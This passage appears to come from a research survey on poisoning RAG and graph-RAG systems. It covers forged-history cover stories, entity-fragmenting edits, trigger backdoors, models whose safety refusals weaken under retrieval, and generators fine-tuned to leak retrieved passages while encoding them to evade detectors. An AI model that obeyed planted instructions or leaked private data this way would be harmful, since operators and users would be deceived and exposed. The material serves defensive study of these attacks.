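GragPoison succeeded about as often against GraphRAG as *PoisonedRAG* did against ordinary RAG. GragPoison's success rates count any wrong answer, so they may include mistakes the system would have made anyway. This probably matters little, because a version of the attack that had to produce one particular wrong answer still succeeded on 74 to 95 percent of questions.

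The savings from shared relations were more modest. GragPoison used 16 to 32 percent fewer tokens per question than *PoisonedRAG*, but the version with chosen answers used more on two of the four datasets. Liang and colleagues built the datasets around questions that share relations, and they acknowledge that the savings depend on this overlap.

### Forged histories

The cover story seems to account for much of GragPoison's success. In tests where the attacker knew the graph, removing the claim that the false relation was more recent lowered the success rate by an average of 18.3 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the story. CorruptRAG also inserts text claiming that the correct answer is out of date, though it was not designed for graphs. Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded about as often as GragPoison against GraphRAG's local search (54.1 versus 53.8 percent).

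The KEPo attack presents a false answer as an update to the true one. The attacker asks the system the target question and notes its answer. A language model then writes a text that begins with an invented earlier situation, moves on to the true fact, and ends with a later event that makes the false answer seem current. Because the text includes the true fact, extraction links the false claim to entities already in the graph.

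KEPo's success rate averaged 72.2 percent on local search and 31.7 percent on global search, compared with 10.7 percent for GragPoison on global search. In a LightRAG test, removing both connecting parts of the history cut KEPo's success rate on local search from 63.3 to 36.6 percent. KEPo did no better than *PoisonedRAG* on ordinary RAG, so its advantage seems to come from getting false claims through the graph.

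### Changing a few words in existing documents

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who edits documents already in the corpus, such as Wikipedia pages, instead of adding new ones. They proposed one attack that changes chosen answers and another that damages the graph as a whole.

The targeted attack looks for a community where a small edit should have a large effect. It scores each community that contains the target entity $e$:

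$$V = \frac{(1+D_e)(1+C_e)}{\log(1+\text{length of the community's summary})}$$

$D_e$ reflects how many links the entity has, and $C_e$ reflects how often it lies on the shortest path between two other entities. The score is highest for a well-connected entity in a community with a short summary. The attack then ranks the source chunks around that entity and has GPT-4o rewrite the top-ranked ones.

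Wen and colleagues tested this attack on *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises, with 20 to 30 questions per document. The attack succeeded on 89.5 to 93.1 percent of target questions, compared with 68.9 to 71.5 percent for *PoisonedRAG*. Its success rate rose from 55.8 percent with one rewritten chunk to 91.2 percent with three.

The smallest edit changed 48 of a reported 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, but the average edit was 155 words there and over 300 in the other two documents. The 94,496 figure looks like a character count, since the book has fewer than 20,000 words in English, so the edited share may be several times larger than reported.

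Wen and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot see the graph, but computing the score above requires the graph's links and communities. An attacker with the source documents could perhaps build a similar graph. Chen and colleagues excluded the method from their comparison because they judged that it needs white-box access to the database.

The second attack needs only the text. Extraction depends on recognising that "the *Ardent*", "the ferry" and "she" are the same vessel. The attack makes such references vaguer, so one entity becomes several unconnected nodes and the paths through it break. Editing 60 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian war left only 28 percent of the original links in GraphRAG's graph. Accuracy fell from 95 to 50 percent on GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 percent on LightRAG, whereas replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 85 percent on both.

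The drop in accuracy is better evidence than the count of broken links, because language models can extract somewhat different graphs from the same text and the comparison didn't include a second graph of the unedited article to measure that variation. Detectors that looked for odd or suspicious text did very badly against both attacks, with a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.13 out of 1.

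### Writing false triples into the graph

Many organisations use an existing knowledge graph instead of extracting one from documents. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked systems built on Freebase, a large graph of general facts. Their attacker can read the graph and insert triples, but cannot delete anything or see the retriever, the generator or the correct answers. Inserted triples must use entities and relations already in the graph, which makes them less conspicuous.

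In one example, a user asks in which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. A false link between Manchester and England completes a path that ends at the United Kingdom. To build such paths, the attacker uses GPT-4 to generate five wrong answers and a language model trained on knowledge graphs to predict which sequence of relations would answer the question. The attacker follows that sequence through the graph and replaces the last step with a link to a wrong answer.

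The attack inserted at most 20 triples per question. The control inserted random false triples about the entity in the question. The table gives F1 scores for four systems on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions. F1 here measures how well a system's list of answers matched the correct list.

| System | No attack | Random triples | Chosen triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
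| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

The random triples did little damage, so the choice of path matters. RoG's large fall should be read with caution, because the attacker planned the false paths with the same public language model that RoG uses to plan its searches. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6 percent of the questions, down from 85.9 percent, so the attack must often have added wrong answers to the list without removing the right one.

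The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90 percent of the attacked questions, but the generators did not always use it. RoG's top answer was one of the attacker's for 43 percent of questions, compared with 14 to 19 percent for the other systems. Retrieving the planted triples was easier than it would be in practice, because Zhao and colleagues inserted them into extracts of about 4,200 triples per question rather than into the whole of Freebase.

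### Text and graph attacks on the same system

These studies used different data and definitions of success, so comparing them does not show whether the graph is easier to poison than the passages. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), compared poisoning the graph with poisoning the passages on one system. The system used LightRAG to answer 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Its graph had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

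Both attacks inserted up to five passages per question through ordinary indexing. The text attack followed *PoisonedRAG*, and the graph attack adapted GragPoison to target shared relations. An attack succeeded only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the false value and none of the required correct values. The text attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack on 22, the opposite of the thesis's preregistered prediction. The gap is too small to show that text attacks are generally stronger, especially after correction for the number of tests.

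It is also not an exact replication of GragPoison. To make the comparison fair, the graph attack used the claim that a different rule applied instead of the claim that the old rule was out of date, which was the most effective part of GragPoison's cover story.

That part was effective in a separate test, where three fabricated notices announced amendments to the regulations in 2026 and all 18 answers repeated them as current. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then said that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Under the strict scoring, none of these answers counted as a successful attack because the correct value was still present, but a builder who believed the answer would use the wrong value.

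### Defences for graph-based systems

Rewording the user's question barely affects GragPoison, because a reworded question usually involves the same entities and relations. In Liang and colleagues' tests, rewording lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 points, and letting the generator use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8 points.

Labelling sources by trustworthiness worked better. When the researchers rated clean texts five out of five and planted ones three out of five, GragPoison still succeeded 45.7 percent of the time on MuSiQue, down from 89.2 percent. The researchers already knew which texts were planted, but an operator would have to judge the sources without that knowledge.

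The construction thesis tested three defences against its graph attack. A provenance filter removed passages from documents not on an approved list. An anchor check compared numbers in the graph's relations with a table of official values, and a citation check withheld answers that the cited text did not clearly support. The first three columns of figures cover 72 poisoned questions, and the last covers 78 clean ones.

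| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Poisoned questions refused | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Anchor check | 16.7% | 44.9% | 0% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |

Of the three defences, only the provenance filter stopped most attacks and kept the system useful. The anchor table covered about half the questions, and the attack mostly disputed which rule applied instead of contradicting a number in the table. The citation check worked by refusing to answer. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and rarely found clear support. Together, the defences reduced attack success to zero, but the system then refused about 80 percent of the poisoned questions.

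The provenance filter removed planted passages, but LightRAG had already used them to write its descriptions of entities and relations. These descriptions combine text from several documents and do not record which document each claim came from. All the attacks that got past the filter succeeded without a planted passage being cited. He inspected the full prompts for two such questions and found the false claim in the graph descriptions.

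The content of a genuine amendment left off the approved list got past the filter in the same way. The system correctly answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment when its passages were filtered out, and 16 when it was on the list. So the filter blocked less than its design suggests, for both false and genuine documents.

The thesis recommends checking documents before the system indexes them. Few researchers have worked on this stage. Xu and colleagues' survey classifies only four of 56 defence papers as mainly protecting the knowledge base, although most attack papers target it. Early checks matter more with a graph, because deleting a planted document's passages does not remove its claims from the merged descriptions. According to Liang and colleagues, GraphRAG has to re-index the whole corpus whenever the documents change.

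## Retrieved documents that weaken a model's safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. Most of this training is designed for requests that arrive alone. In a RAG system, the generator receives the request along with several retrieved passages, and many models then refuse less often. This can happen with ordinary Wikipedia passages and no attacker. Planted documents can raise the rate of unsafe answers further, and an attacker can use a trigger to limit their effect to chosen questions. The evidence is strongest for the effect of retrieval without planted documents.

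### Harmless passages and unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For each question, BM25 retrieved the top five of about 20 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate safety model judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

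Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, particularly about well-known malware, so the researchers also checked the passages for harmful content. For 94.7 percent of the questions, all five passages were harmless. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | No retrieval | Only harmless passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
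| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The middle column covers nearly all the questions, so comparing it with the first is fair. The last column covers a small and unusual group, mostly questions about malware, so part of the jump may come from the questions themselves. A passage counted as unsafe only if two judge models agreed, so some passages labeled "harmless" probably contain material someone could misuse.

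Two of the models that barely changed are weak evidence of robustness. Zephyr's makers had removed its safety training, so there was little left to weaken. Gemma was bad at using documents, refusing 22 percent of harmless questions even when the retrieved text contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of robustness because it had the highest accuracy on those harmless questions and still rarely gave an unsafe answer.

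An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved passages were harmless, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model misused harmless information, as when it turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful material from its training, despite instructions to use only the passages.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar drop in refusals when they let five models search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 96 to 85 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 96 to 68 percent for Qwen2.5 3B. With added safety instructions, Qwen's refusal rate rose to 84 percent, but GPT-4o mini's fell to 76 percent.

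In another test, on Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety. Retrieving ten documents per search and running four rounds of searches added little to the drop. Making the search much more accurate did not reduce safety further, and often improved safety slightly.

### What causes the change

An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a bare request but does not cover summarising sources, which is the model's task in a RAG system. They also found that jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safety training) optimised without retrieval mostly failed when retrieval was used. A model's safety behaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in the other, and retrieval does not help every kind of attack.

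If retrieved documents weaken safety training because that training didn't include retrieval, then including it should help. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents with rewards for both safety and usefulness, and cut harmful output by over 90 percent compared with an agent tuned for usefulness. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because tuning for usefulness may itself have weakened the comparison agent's refusals, and the new training also penalised unsafe search queries.

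One possible explanation is that retrieved passages weaken safety training by making the prompt much longer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this with 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer at least in part. They gave the documents directly to five open models, so retriever quality could not affect the results. The table shows how often responses contained the harmful information requested.

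| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Length cannot be the main cause, because the condition with the answer had by far the largest effect with only one document, while the other two usually used three. The models behaved most safely with random documents, but they often declined because the documents did not cover the subject rather than because the request was harmful.

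These results mostly fit a second explanation, that developers train and instruct models to rely on the text they receive. A model then repeats a dangerous answer if the text contains one, and otherwise reports that it found nothing. If so, the models that use documents best should also give the most harmful answers, but the models that did better on harmless questions tended to reveal less harmful information. With only five models, that correlation could easily be chance.

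A model's reliance on retrieved text also can't explain harmful details that the text doesn't contain. When safety models judged the responses, documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer clearly raised the harm rate for Qwen, raised it slightly for Phi, and left the other three models at about their usual rate or below. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from its training.

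Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, looked more closely at this effect. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, which ranged from warnings against the behaviour to material that helps with it. A model fetched the page and then answered, and GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages for eight open models:

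| Page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| On the topic, opposing the behaviour | 2.25 |
| On the topic, enabling the behaviour | 2.91 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |

Even pages that warned against the behaviour made answers more harmful for seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable for five. In one example, a page about evacuation for fire wardens led Qwen2.5 14B to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. The researchers attribute this to the page activating related knowledge the model already has. Harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and masking the subject's keywords while keeping the warning tone restored refusals. The unrelated pages came with the same instructions but had no such effect, so telling a model to answer from a page is not enough to make its answers more harmful.

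Much of the apparent disagreement between the two 2026 studies about how common this is may come from their choice of models. Both found a strong effect in Qwen models and a weak or inconsistent one elsewhere. Four of the eight open models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Pages opposing the behaviour raised the score by an average of 0.70 for those four and 0.20 for the other four.

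Agents also show what Nawal and colleagues call a commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request after it has already acted on it. Across all on-topic pages, the average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page earlier, after a harmless request. In ordinary RAG, the software fetches the passages before the generator does anything, so the closest comparison is their test with the page text placed directly in the prompt, which scored 2.47.

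### Whether newer models still show the effect

The effect persists in 2026 tests, but it is small in the models that refuse most reliably. Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models. Pages opposing the behaviour raised the harm score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, compared with 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a page, the Claude model scored 1.00, the lowest possible.

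Developers have since replaced all of these models. The harmful-question studies do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, and providers' terms of service are an obstacle to testing them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken those terms.

The closest evidence on a recent model concerns an agent's memory. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 and several Claude models kept notes from harmless interactions and could use them in later tasks. Some of these notes, including ones about what to prioritise, made GPT-5.6 take unsafe actions more often. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that retrieve records of earlier tasks. The records were harmless, but their descriptions of how to carry out actions could override the agents' caution in sensitive situations. The GPT-5.6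 result concerns unsafe actions rather than refusals of harmful requests, but it is some evidence that harmless stored text still affects the safety of newer models.

### Planted files in early chatbots

Two 2024 studies that tested planted files are now mainly of historical interest. In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked GPTs, the custom chatbots that people can build on ChatGPT by writing instructions and uploading files. They built four chatbots, one each for adult, abusive, privacy-violating and illegal content, and uploaded files of prohibited material. The chatbots gave prohibited answers in 64.3 percent of tests with GPT-3.5 and 34.8 percent with GPT-4, compared with 3.0 and 1.0 percent when the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT directly.

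Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned LangChain*, ran a similar attack on six models, five of them Chinese, through a popular open-source RAG application. The rates are averages over the six models:

| Type of harmful content | Asked directly | With planted files |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dangerous behaviour | 15.39% | 88.56% |
| Misuse of chemicals | 12.33% | 79.04% |
| Illegal discrimination | 6.03% | 82.69% |

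The increases are large, but it is unclear how much the files contributed. In both studies the researchers also wrote the system's instructions, which an attacker who can only add a document to another organisation's corpus could not do. Neither study reports results for harmless files under the same instructions, so retrieval itself may account for some of the increases. The attacker in *PANDORA* is also more like a user trying to get around ChatGPT's rules than an outsider harming a company's customers.

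*RAG-Safety-Bench* gives better evidence that a document's content matters, though it involved no attack. A single genuine Wikipedia article containing the answer raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful information from 6.4 to 41.3 percent, while articles on the same topic without the answer did not raise it. An attacker could presumably get a similar result by planting plain, accurate text.

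### Harmful output after a trigger

In some of their Phantom tests, Chaudhari and colleagues got models to insult or threaten users who asked harmless questions containing the trigger.

Neither attack ever succeeded when the document contained the command without the generator string. The models refused the command, so retrieval alone did not overcome their safety training. To overcome it, the attacker had to search longer for a generator string than for Phantom's other goals. Insults were easier to produce than threats, which fits with safety training putting more priority on preventing threats.

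TrojanRAG used a backdoored retriever to fetch planted passages for harmful questions. Cheng and colleagues tested it on five models and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Depending on the model, 29 to 92 percent of responses were harmful with the attacker's triggers, and 24 to 90 percent with ordinary phrases users might type. When the researchers asked the questions directly, the rate was below 10 percent. LLaMA and ChatGLM were more resistant than the other models.

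That comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect, because the increase also includes the effects of the planted passages and of retrieval itself. A better baseline would be the same poisoned system answering the same harmful questions without the trigger. That system might well have a higher rate than a model without retrieval, since it retrieves ordinary passages even when the trigger is absent.

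## Telling retrieval poisoning from backdoors and prompt injection

Phantom's planted document goes by at least three names. Chaudhari and colleagues, who designed the attack, call it backdoor poisoning. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as indirect prompt injection but also lists it among attacks that poison the knowledge database. Xu and colleagues' survey classifies it as knowledge poisoning. These names are compatible because "backdoor" describes when the document takes effect, "injection" describes what it contains, and "poisoning" describes where the attacker put it. But security teams choose filters and audits by the name of the threat, so a loose name can lead them to choose the wrong defense.

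### Instructions inside retrieved text

Prompt injection uses text to make a language model depart from the task its developer set. In the direct form, the user types the text. In the indirect form, an outsider hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), and Xu and colleagues credit them with establishing it as an attack path. The attack works because the generator receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable sign of which parts to obey.

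An injected instruction works only if the retriever passes it to the model. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that this separates injection from poisoning, because attackers don't write injected instructions to rank high, so the retriever doesn't select them. The paper's own results weaken this argument. On Natural Questions, planted instructions had a retrieval F1 of 0.75, against 0.94 for the black-box texts of *PoisonedRAG*. The instructions made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's answer to 80 percent of the target questions, compared with 54 percent for the *PoisonedRAG* texts. They probably ranked so well because they repeated the wording of the target question, which suggests that an attacker can, with some effort, make an instruction as retrievable as a false claim.

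### Four questions and eight cases

Four questions separate the notions better:

1. Did the attacker alter a model's weights, the retrieval corpus, or only the input to the current request?
2. Does the behaviour need a trigger?
3. Does the text make a claim or give an instruction?
4. Does the effect last beyond one session?

| Case | What changed | Trigger | Claim or instruction | Lasts beyond the session | Best name |
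|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False article with no instruction | Corpus | No | Claim | Yes | Retrieval poisoning |
| Instruction on a page found by live search | Current input | No | Instruction | No, unless the system stores it | Indirect prompt injection |
| Phantom's document | Corpus | Yes | Instruction | Yes | Retrieval poisoning that carries an indirect prompt injection |
| Backdoored retriever over a clean corpus | Retriever's weights | Yes | Neither | Yes | Backdoor |
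| False entry an agent wrote into its own memory | Memory | Usually not | Claim | Yes | Retrieval poisoning, if an attacker caused it |
| Generator trained to leak retrieved text | Generator's weights | Yes | Neither | Yes | Backdoor |
| Honest document that is wrong | Corpus | No | Claim | Yes | Error |
| Marketing copy written to be retrieved | Corpus | No | Usually a claim | Yes | Depends on the content and on permission |

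The questions are largely independent. BadRAG's one-sided news articles had a trigger but contained no instructions, while the planted commands that Zou and colleagues used as a baseline had no trigger.

A malicious page found by live search is the clearest case of injection without retrieval poisoning, because the page is not in the operator's corpus. But the page stays online, so another user's search may fetch it too. If the system saves a copy in an index or memory, that copy becomes a planted document.

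Persistence is a poor way to tell prompt injection from poisoning, because how long an effect lasts depends on where the text is stored, regardless of whether it contains an instruction or a claim. The security company Vectra AI says in *Data poisoning* that the effect of an injection typically ends with the session, while poisoned data do harm until somebody cleans them up. But OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, now counts injections that persist in memory as prompt injection in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti adds that an injection stored in a memory or a RAG corpus affects every later interaction that reads it.

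An agent's memory is a retrieval corpus that the agent can write to. Suppose a malicious email causes the agent to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The email is a prompt injection. The note then acts as a planted document in every later session, although the attacker never had access to the memory. The agent might have written the same note after misreading an honest email.

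The four questions also have the same answers for a deliberately false article and an honest mistake. Only the author's intention differs, and the generator has no access to it. OWASP's 2026 definition of data and model poisoning, as Vectra AI quotes it, includes manipulation by "an adversary (or unsafe process)". That would cover some accidents, such as an unreviewed draft that the indexing software picks up. An honest error is not an attack, but the operator has to find and remove it in the same way.

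Marketing copy is harder to classify because companies legitimately write pages for search engines to find. A clear and accurate product page is ordinary publishing. False claims about a rival have the same effect as a planted article, and hidden instructions to recommend the product are an indirect prompt injection. Accuracy alone doesn't make a page harmless, since BadRAG's accurate articles also biased the answers. Permission also matters, because a supplier who secretly adds sales copy to a customer's internal knowledge base has abused its access, while an operator who indexes the open web has accepted copy from everyone.

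### Generators trained to leak what they read

A RAG system may output its private passages even if nobody has planted anything in its corpus. In the test on Enron's emails, Phantom's document caused the leak. Peng and colleagues produced the same kind of leak by poisoning the data used to fine-tune the generator, without changing the retriever or the corpus.

Each poisoned training example contains several documents, a question and a trigger word, and the target output is a copy of the documents. The fine-tuned generator learns to copy whatever documents precede the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's corpus contains. Once the system is running, an attacker with ordinary customer access types a question with the trigger and receives the retrieved passages.

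With 5 percent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the backdoor attack succeeded an average of 94.1 percent of the time on Gemma-2B-IT across four sets of medical questions. Three attacks that instructed the same model to reveal its context succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, because the model was bad at following such instructions. A backdoor doesn't depend on that ability, since the model learns the behaviour during fine-tuning. Across three generators and the four question sets, the backdoor succeeded at least 89 percent of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations, but only 30.6 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical research questions.

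An operator can catch a copied passage by comparing the output with the retrieved text. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second version to paraphrase, but its success rate on Gemma fell to 63.6 percent. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the generator to encode the passages by spelling each word backwards with its length in front. The attacker decodes the output with another language model. The trigger is an emoji, and the attack poisons 40 percent of the fine-tuning examples by default.

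Chen and colleagues tested three generators with about 3 billion parameters on medical dialogues, Enron emails and computer code. The attack succeeded 58 to 100 percent of the time. Three detection methods lowered that rate by at most 10 percentage points, but lowered the rate for plain copying by up to 100 points. Backward text looks strange, though, so a check for ordinary language might catch text that a similarity check misses.

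The figures for code also need to be corrected for a high baseline. An extraction counted as a success if its overlap with the retrieved text exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and generators without a backdoor exceeded that threshold 40 to 44 percent of the time, presumably because coding assistants reuse retrieved code as part of their normal work.

Both attacks are backdoors in the strict sense, because training changed the weights and a trigger activates the behaviour. Cleaning the corpus would leave the attacker less to steal but would not remove the backdoors.

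### Whether a triggered document is a backdoor

Phantom's document is harder to categorise. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that it has the same effects as a classic backdoor, because the misbehaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. An attacker has to corrupt a classifier's training to achieve this, but only needs to add a document to a RAG system. A user who saw only questions and answers could not tell Phantom from a backdoored retriever.

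Corpus poisoning, however, does not change any model, so the same retriever and generator would behave normally over a clean corpus. The usual definitions also place a backdoor inside a model, as OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* does. The remedy differs too, since an operator can delete a planted document, while the backdoor in *Backdoor in the Loop* survived further training.

Deleting poisoned text works only if the deletion reaches the search index. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language article on poisoned knowledge bases, tested this with an unreviewed edit that changed a refund period from 30 to 180 days and contained no instruction. Eric then revoked the edit in the list of approved sources but did not rebuild the searchable copy. The model still received the 180-day version in all five runs, and this stopped only after a rebuild. The test's design made this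 result almost inevitable, but real systems also keep indexes and caches apart from their source documents. A construction thesis by He found a similar problem in a knowledge graph, where false claims survived in merged descriptions after a filter had removed the planted passages.

So deletion can take more work than the objection implies, but it never requires retraining a model. The backdoor is best described as part of the system rather than of its models.

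An operator can look for the source of the behaviour by swapping components, but the results are easy to misread. A new retriever would probably stop a Phantom attack, because its planted documents transfer poorly between retrievers, and the operator might then wrongly blame the old retriever. A better test is to run the suspicious question over a trusted copy of the corpus. If the behaviour continues, the cause is in a model or the surrounding software. If it stops, the retriever may still have been tampered with, since most attacks on retrievers also rely on planted documents.

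### Whether one question can be a trigger

The planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* did not change the answers to other questions, so their effect, like a backdoor's, is conditional and hidden. But the target question should not be called a trigger, because every document in a corpus, planted or not, is retrieved only for questions it matches. If a match were enough, every passage would have a trigger, and the term would no longer distinguish poisoned passages from ordinary ones.

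The term "backdoor" is useful when an attacker can keep one part of the input fixed and let everything else vary. In *Phantom*, for example, the word "Xbox" activates the poisoned document whether the user asks about prices or repairs. *PoisonedRAG* targets whole questions, which leaves nothing else to vary, so Chaudhari and colleagues class it as targeted poisoning and reserve "backdoor" for attacks like *Phantom*. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish fixed targets, which are questions the attacker knows in advance, from aggregate targets, which include unknown future questions about a person, topic or claim.

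*DisarmRAG* shows that a single question can be a trigger. Its edited retriever returned an unrelated instruction for one chosen question, and the instruction's content cannot explain why it was retrieved. Retrieving text that gives a false answer to a question doesn't require a trigger, because retrievers are designed to fetch text on the question's subject.

BadRAG lies between these cases. Its topics are triggers because they work on questions the attacker has never seen, but an article about Trump is also a natural match for a question about Trump.

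### How OWASP and the survey draw the lines

OWASP (2026) compiled its list of the top 10 security risks for LLM applications from the judgment of hundreds of security experts and a large collection of incidents. The list ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*).

These categories overlap by design. Eric explains them as different questions about the same system. The poisoning entry concerns how untrusted content gets into the data the system relies on and stays there. The injection entry concerns whether text in the input is meant to change the model's task. The vector entry concerns whether an attacker has manipulated similarity scores, search filters or the separation between customers' data so that harmful text reaches the top-k results. On this reading,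 Phantom's document belongs under all three, while the false refund policy belongs only under poisoning.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection more loosely, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Taken literally, that includes a false article with no instruction in it. The term would then cover nearly everything in the table, so Eric's narrower definition is more useful.

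A downloaded retriever with a backdoor fits two entries on the list. The poisoning entry covers manipulated models as well as data, and the supply chain entry, according to SC Media, includes third-party models that attackers have poisoned or replaced.

The poisoning entry in OWASP's 2025 edition was less clear about retrieval. It covered data that a system converts into vectors, but explained the danger only in terms of training data. It recommended keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, where an operator can correct it without retraining, and using RAG to reduce invented answers. Both make sense for protecting model weights, but an operator whose corpus is the target already uses a vector database and RAG.

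Labels also affect how common each threat appears to be. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Experts' votes made up three-quarters of each entry's score and the incidents one quarter. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to good defences, which may be right, but the way incidents were classified could also have contributed, because a planted document containing an instruction fits more than one entry. Retrieval poisoning is probably undercounted, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products rather than false documents in one company's corpus.

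Xu and colleagues avoid double counting by classifying each attack by the first point in the pipeline where the attacker acts. Phantom therefore counts as knowledge poisoning even though it includes an instruction. Under this rule, most attack papers fall under knowledge poisoning, and only one, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, falls under the exploitation of retrieved context. This doesn't mean that researchers ignore planted instructions, because attacks such as Phantom that use them are counted as knowledge poisoning.

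The rule also separates some similar attacks. Cheng and colleagues' TrojanRAG and Clop and Teglia's backdoored retriever attack both train a retriever to link a trigger with planted text, but TrojanRAG appears under manipulated retrieval and Clop and Teglia's attack appears under knowledge poisoning.

### What turns on the label

A filter that looks for commands may find Phantom's document, but it would miss a false refund policy that contains no commands. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that prompt injection detectors can limit the harm once a text reaches the generator, but cannot by themselves stop an attacker from poisoning the corpus or manipulating retrieval. Similarly, an auditor who read every document in the corpus could find a planted article, but would not detect an attack that tampers with the retriever and uses genuine articles.

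Security teams use the MITRE ATLAS catalogue to match attacks with countermeasures, so the label they give an attack can narrow their choice of defence. According to Vectra AI, the July 2026 version lists seven countermeasures for training-data poisoning, including cleaning the data, validating the model and recording where the data came from. It lists two for RAG poisoning: guardrails around the model and tests by simulated attackers. The RAG entry does not include recording where documents came from, although a filter based on such records was the most useful defence in He's thesis.

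Whether an attack has a trigger affects how an operator should test for it. Checking the passages retrieved for a known question may be enough when the attack targets only that question. If the attack targets every future question that mentions a company, the operator has to look for a pattern across many answers, for instance by comparing the system's answers about that company with those about its rivals. Xu and colleagues find that 31 of 64 attack papers have aggregate targets, but only two of 56 defence papers present protection against such attacks.

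## Whether the retrieval store is a separate stage of attack

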